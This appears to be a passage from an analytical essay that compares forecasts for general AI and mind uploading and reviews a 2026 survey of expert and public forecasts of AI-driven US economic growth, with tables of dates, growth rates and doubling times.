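| General AI without uploading | Uploading | Doublings left | Wait after uploading, at one doubling a month | Wait after uploading, at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
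| 300 years away (Hanson) | 150 years away | 10 | 10 months | 10 years |
| 2047 (ESPAI, HLMI) | 2064 (Sandberg) | None | General AI comes first | General AI comes first |
| About 2057 (LEAP experts) | 2064 (Sandberg) | None | General AI comes first | General AI comes first |
| About 2057 (LEAP experts) | 2048 (Schons's optimistic projection) | 0.6 | 18 days | 7 months |
| 2116 (ESPAI, FAOL) | 2064 (Sandberg) | 3.5 | 3.5 months | 3.5 years |

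If general AI arrives in the 2040s or 2050s and uploading in the 2060s, uploading doesn't bring general AI forward. If uploading comes first, it brings general AI forward by nearly the whole gap between the two dates, whether the economy then doubles monthly or yearly. In the last row, the gain is about 52 years with monthly doubling and 48 with yearly doubling.

That row also shows how much the forecasts depend on the survey's wording. AI researchers put HLMI well before Sandberg's date for uploading, but the same researchers put FAOL half a century after it. Cheap emulations with good robot bodies could bring about FAOL themselves, so the 2116 date is useful here only as a forecast for machines built in other ways.

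A single forecast date leaves out futures in which general AI is unusually difficult. LEAP's experts give about a 40% chance that it will arrive after 2065 or never. Uploading could still have a large effect in those futures, for example by bringing general AI forward from 2090 to the 2060s.

Applying the formula in reverse reveals a weakness. Suppose general AI arrives in 2047 and makes the economy double every month, while uploading would otherwise have taken until 2064. The remaining 17 years of progress equal 1.1 economic doublings, so by the formula, uploading should follow in about five weeks. But growing the neurons for the necessary experiments could take longer than that. Faster economic growth doesn't shorten work that takes a fixed physical time, and AI development includes some work of this kind too.

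### Growth forecasts without uploading

If general AI comes before mind uploading, the economic timetable depends on its effect on growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about this effect between October 2025 and February 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results as a working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

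Respondents forecast growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces, both overall and for a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably. The table gives the median forecasts of average yearly growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress | Doubling time at the last rate |
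|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 16 years |

Economists forecast that rapid AI progress would shorten the US economy's doubling time from 28 years to 20. Hanson expects emulations to shorten the world economy's doubling time from 15 years to one month, a 180-fold change. Even the economists' modest acceleration would matter over Hanson's long timescale, cutting the 150 years left after uploading to about 107, but it would make very little difference to a forecast for the 2050s.

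The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, so it has little effect on their overall forecast. They were also much less certain about growth in that scenario, with median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of 1% and 7% for 2045–49. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%, but even at 10% a year, an economy takes more than seven years to double.

The economists most often attributed their caution to the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt machines that do most tasks as cheaply as people.

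Their employment forecasts suggest another reason. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% today. The economists seem to have imagined a world in which human labour remains essential, whereas Hanson and Binder get fast growth by assuming that firms can manufacture nearly all the workers they need. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, from Coefficient Giving, explains that in standard growth models, machines that substitute very effectively for workers usually produce explosive growth, because more machines make more output, which pays for still more machines.

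Economists who consider full substitution plausible give higher odds of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance at roughly 50% by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The survey also has a low response rate. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. After checks on their expertise, 69 economists remained. The economists who took part had less experience than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

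Binder's figures and the survey also measure different things. He counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because goods that machines make in huge quantities become very cheap. Steel and electricity output could therefore double every year while GDP grew much more slowly, especially if people spent most of their money on services they still wanted from other people. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since an economy with a thousand times as many machines would be hard to describe as growing at 3.5%.

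Even if experts agreed on when general AI would arrive, they would still disagree about long-run growth. Karger and colleagues found that this disagreement came mostly from differing views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from differing views on how soon it would arrive.
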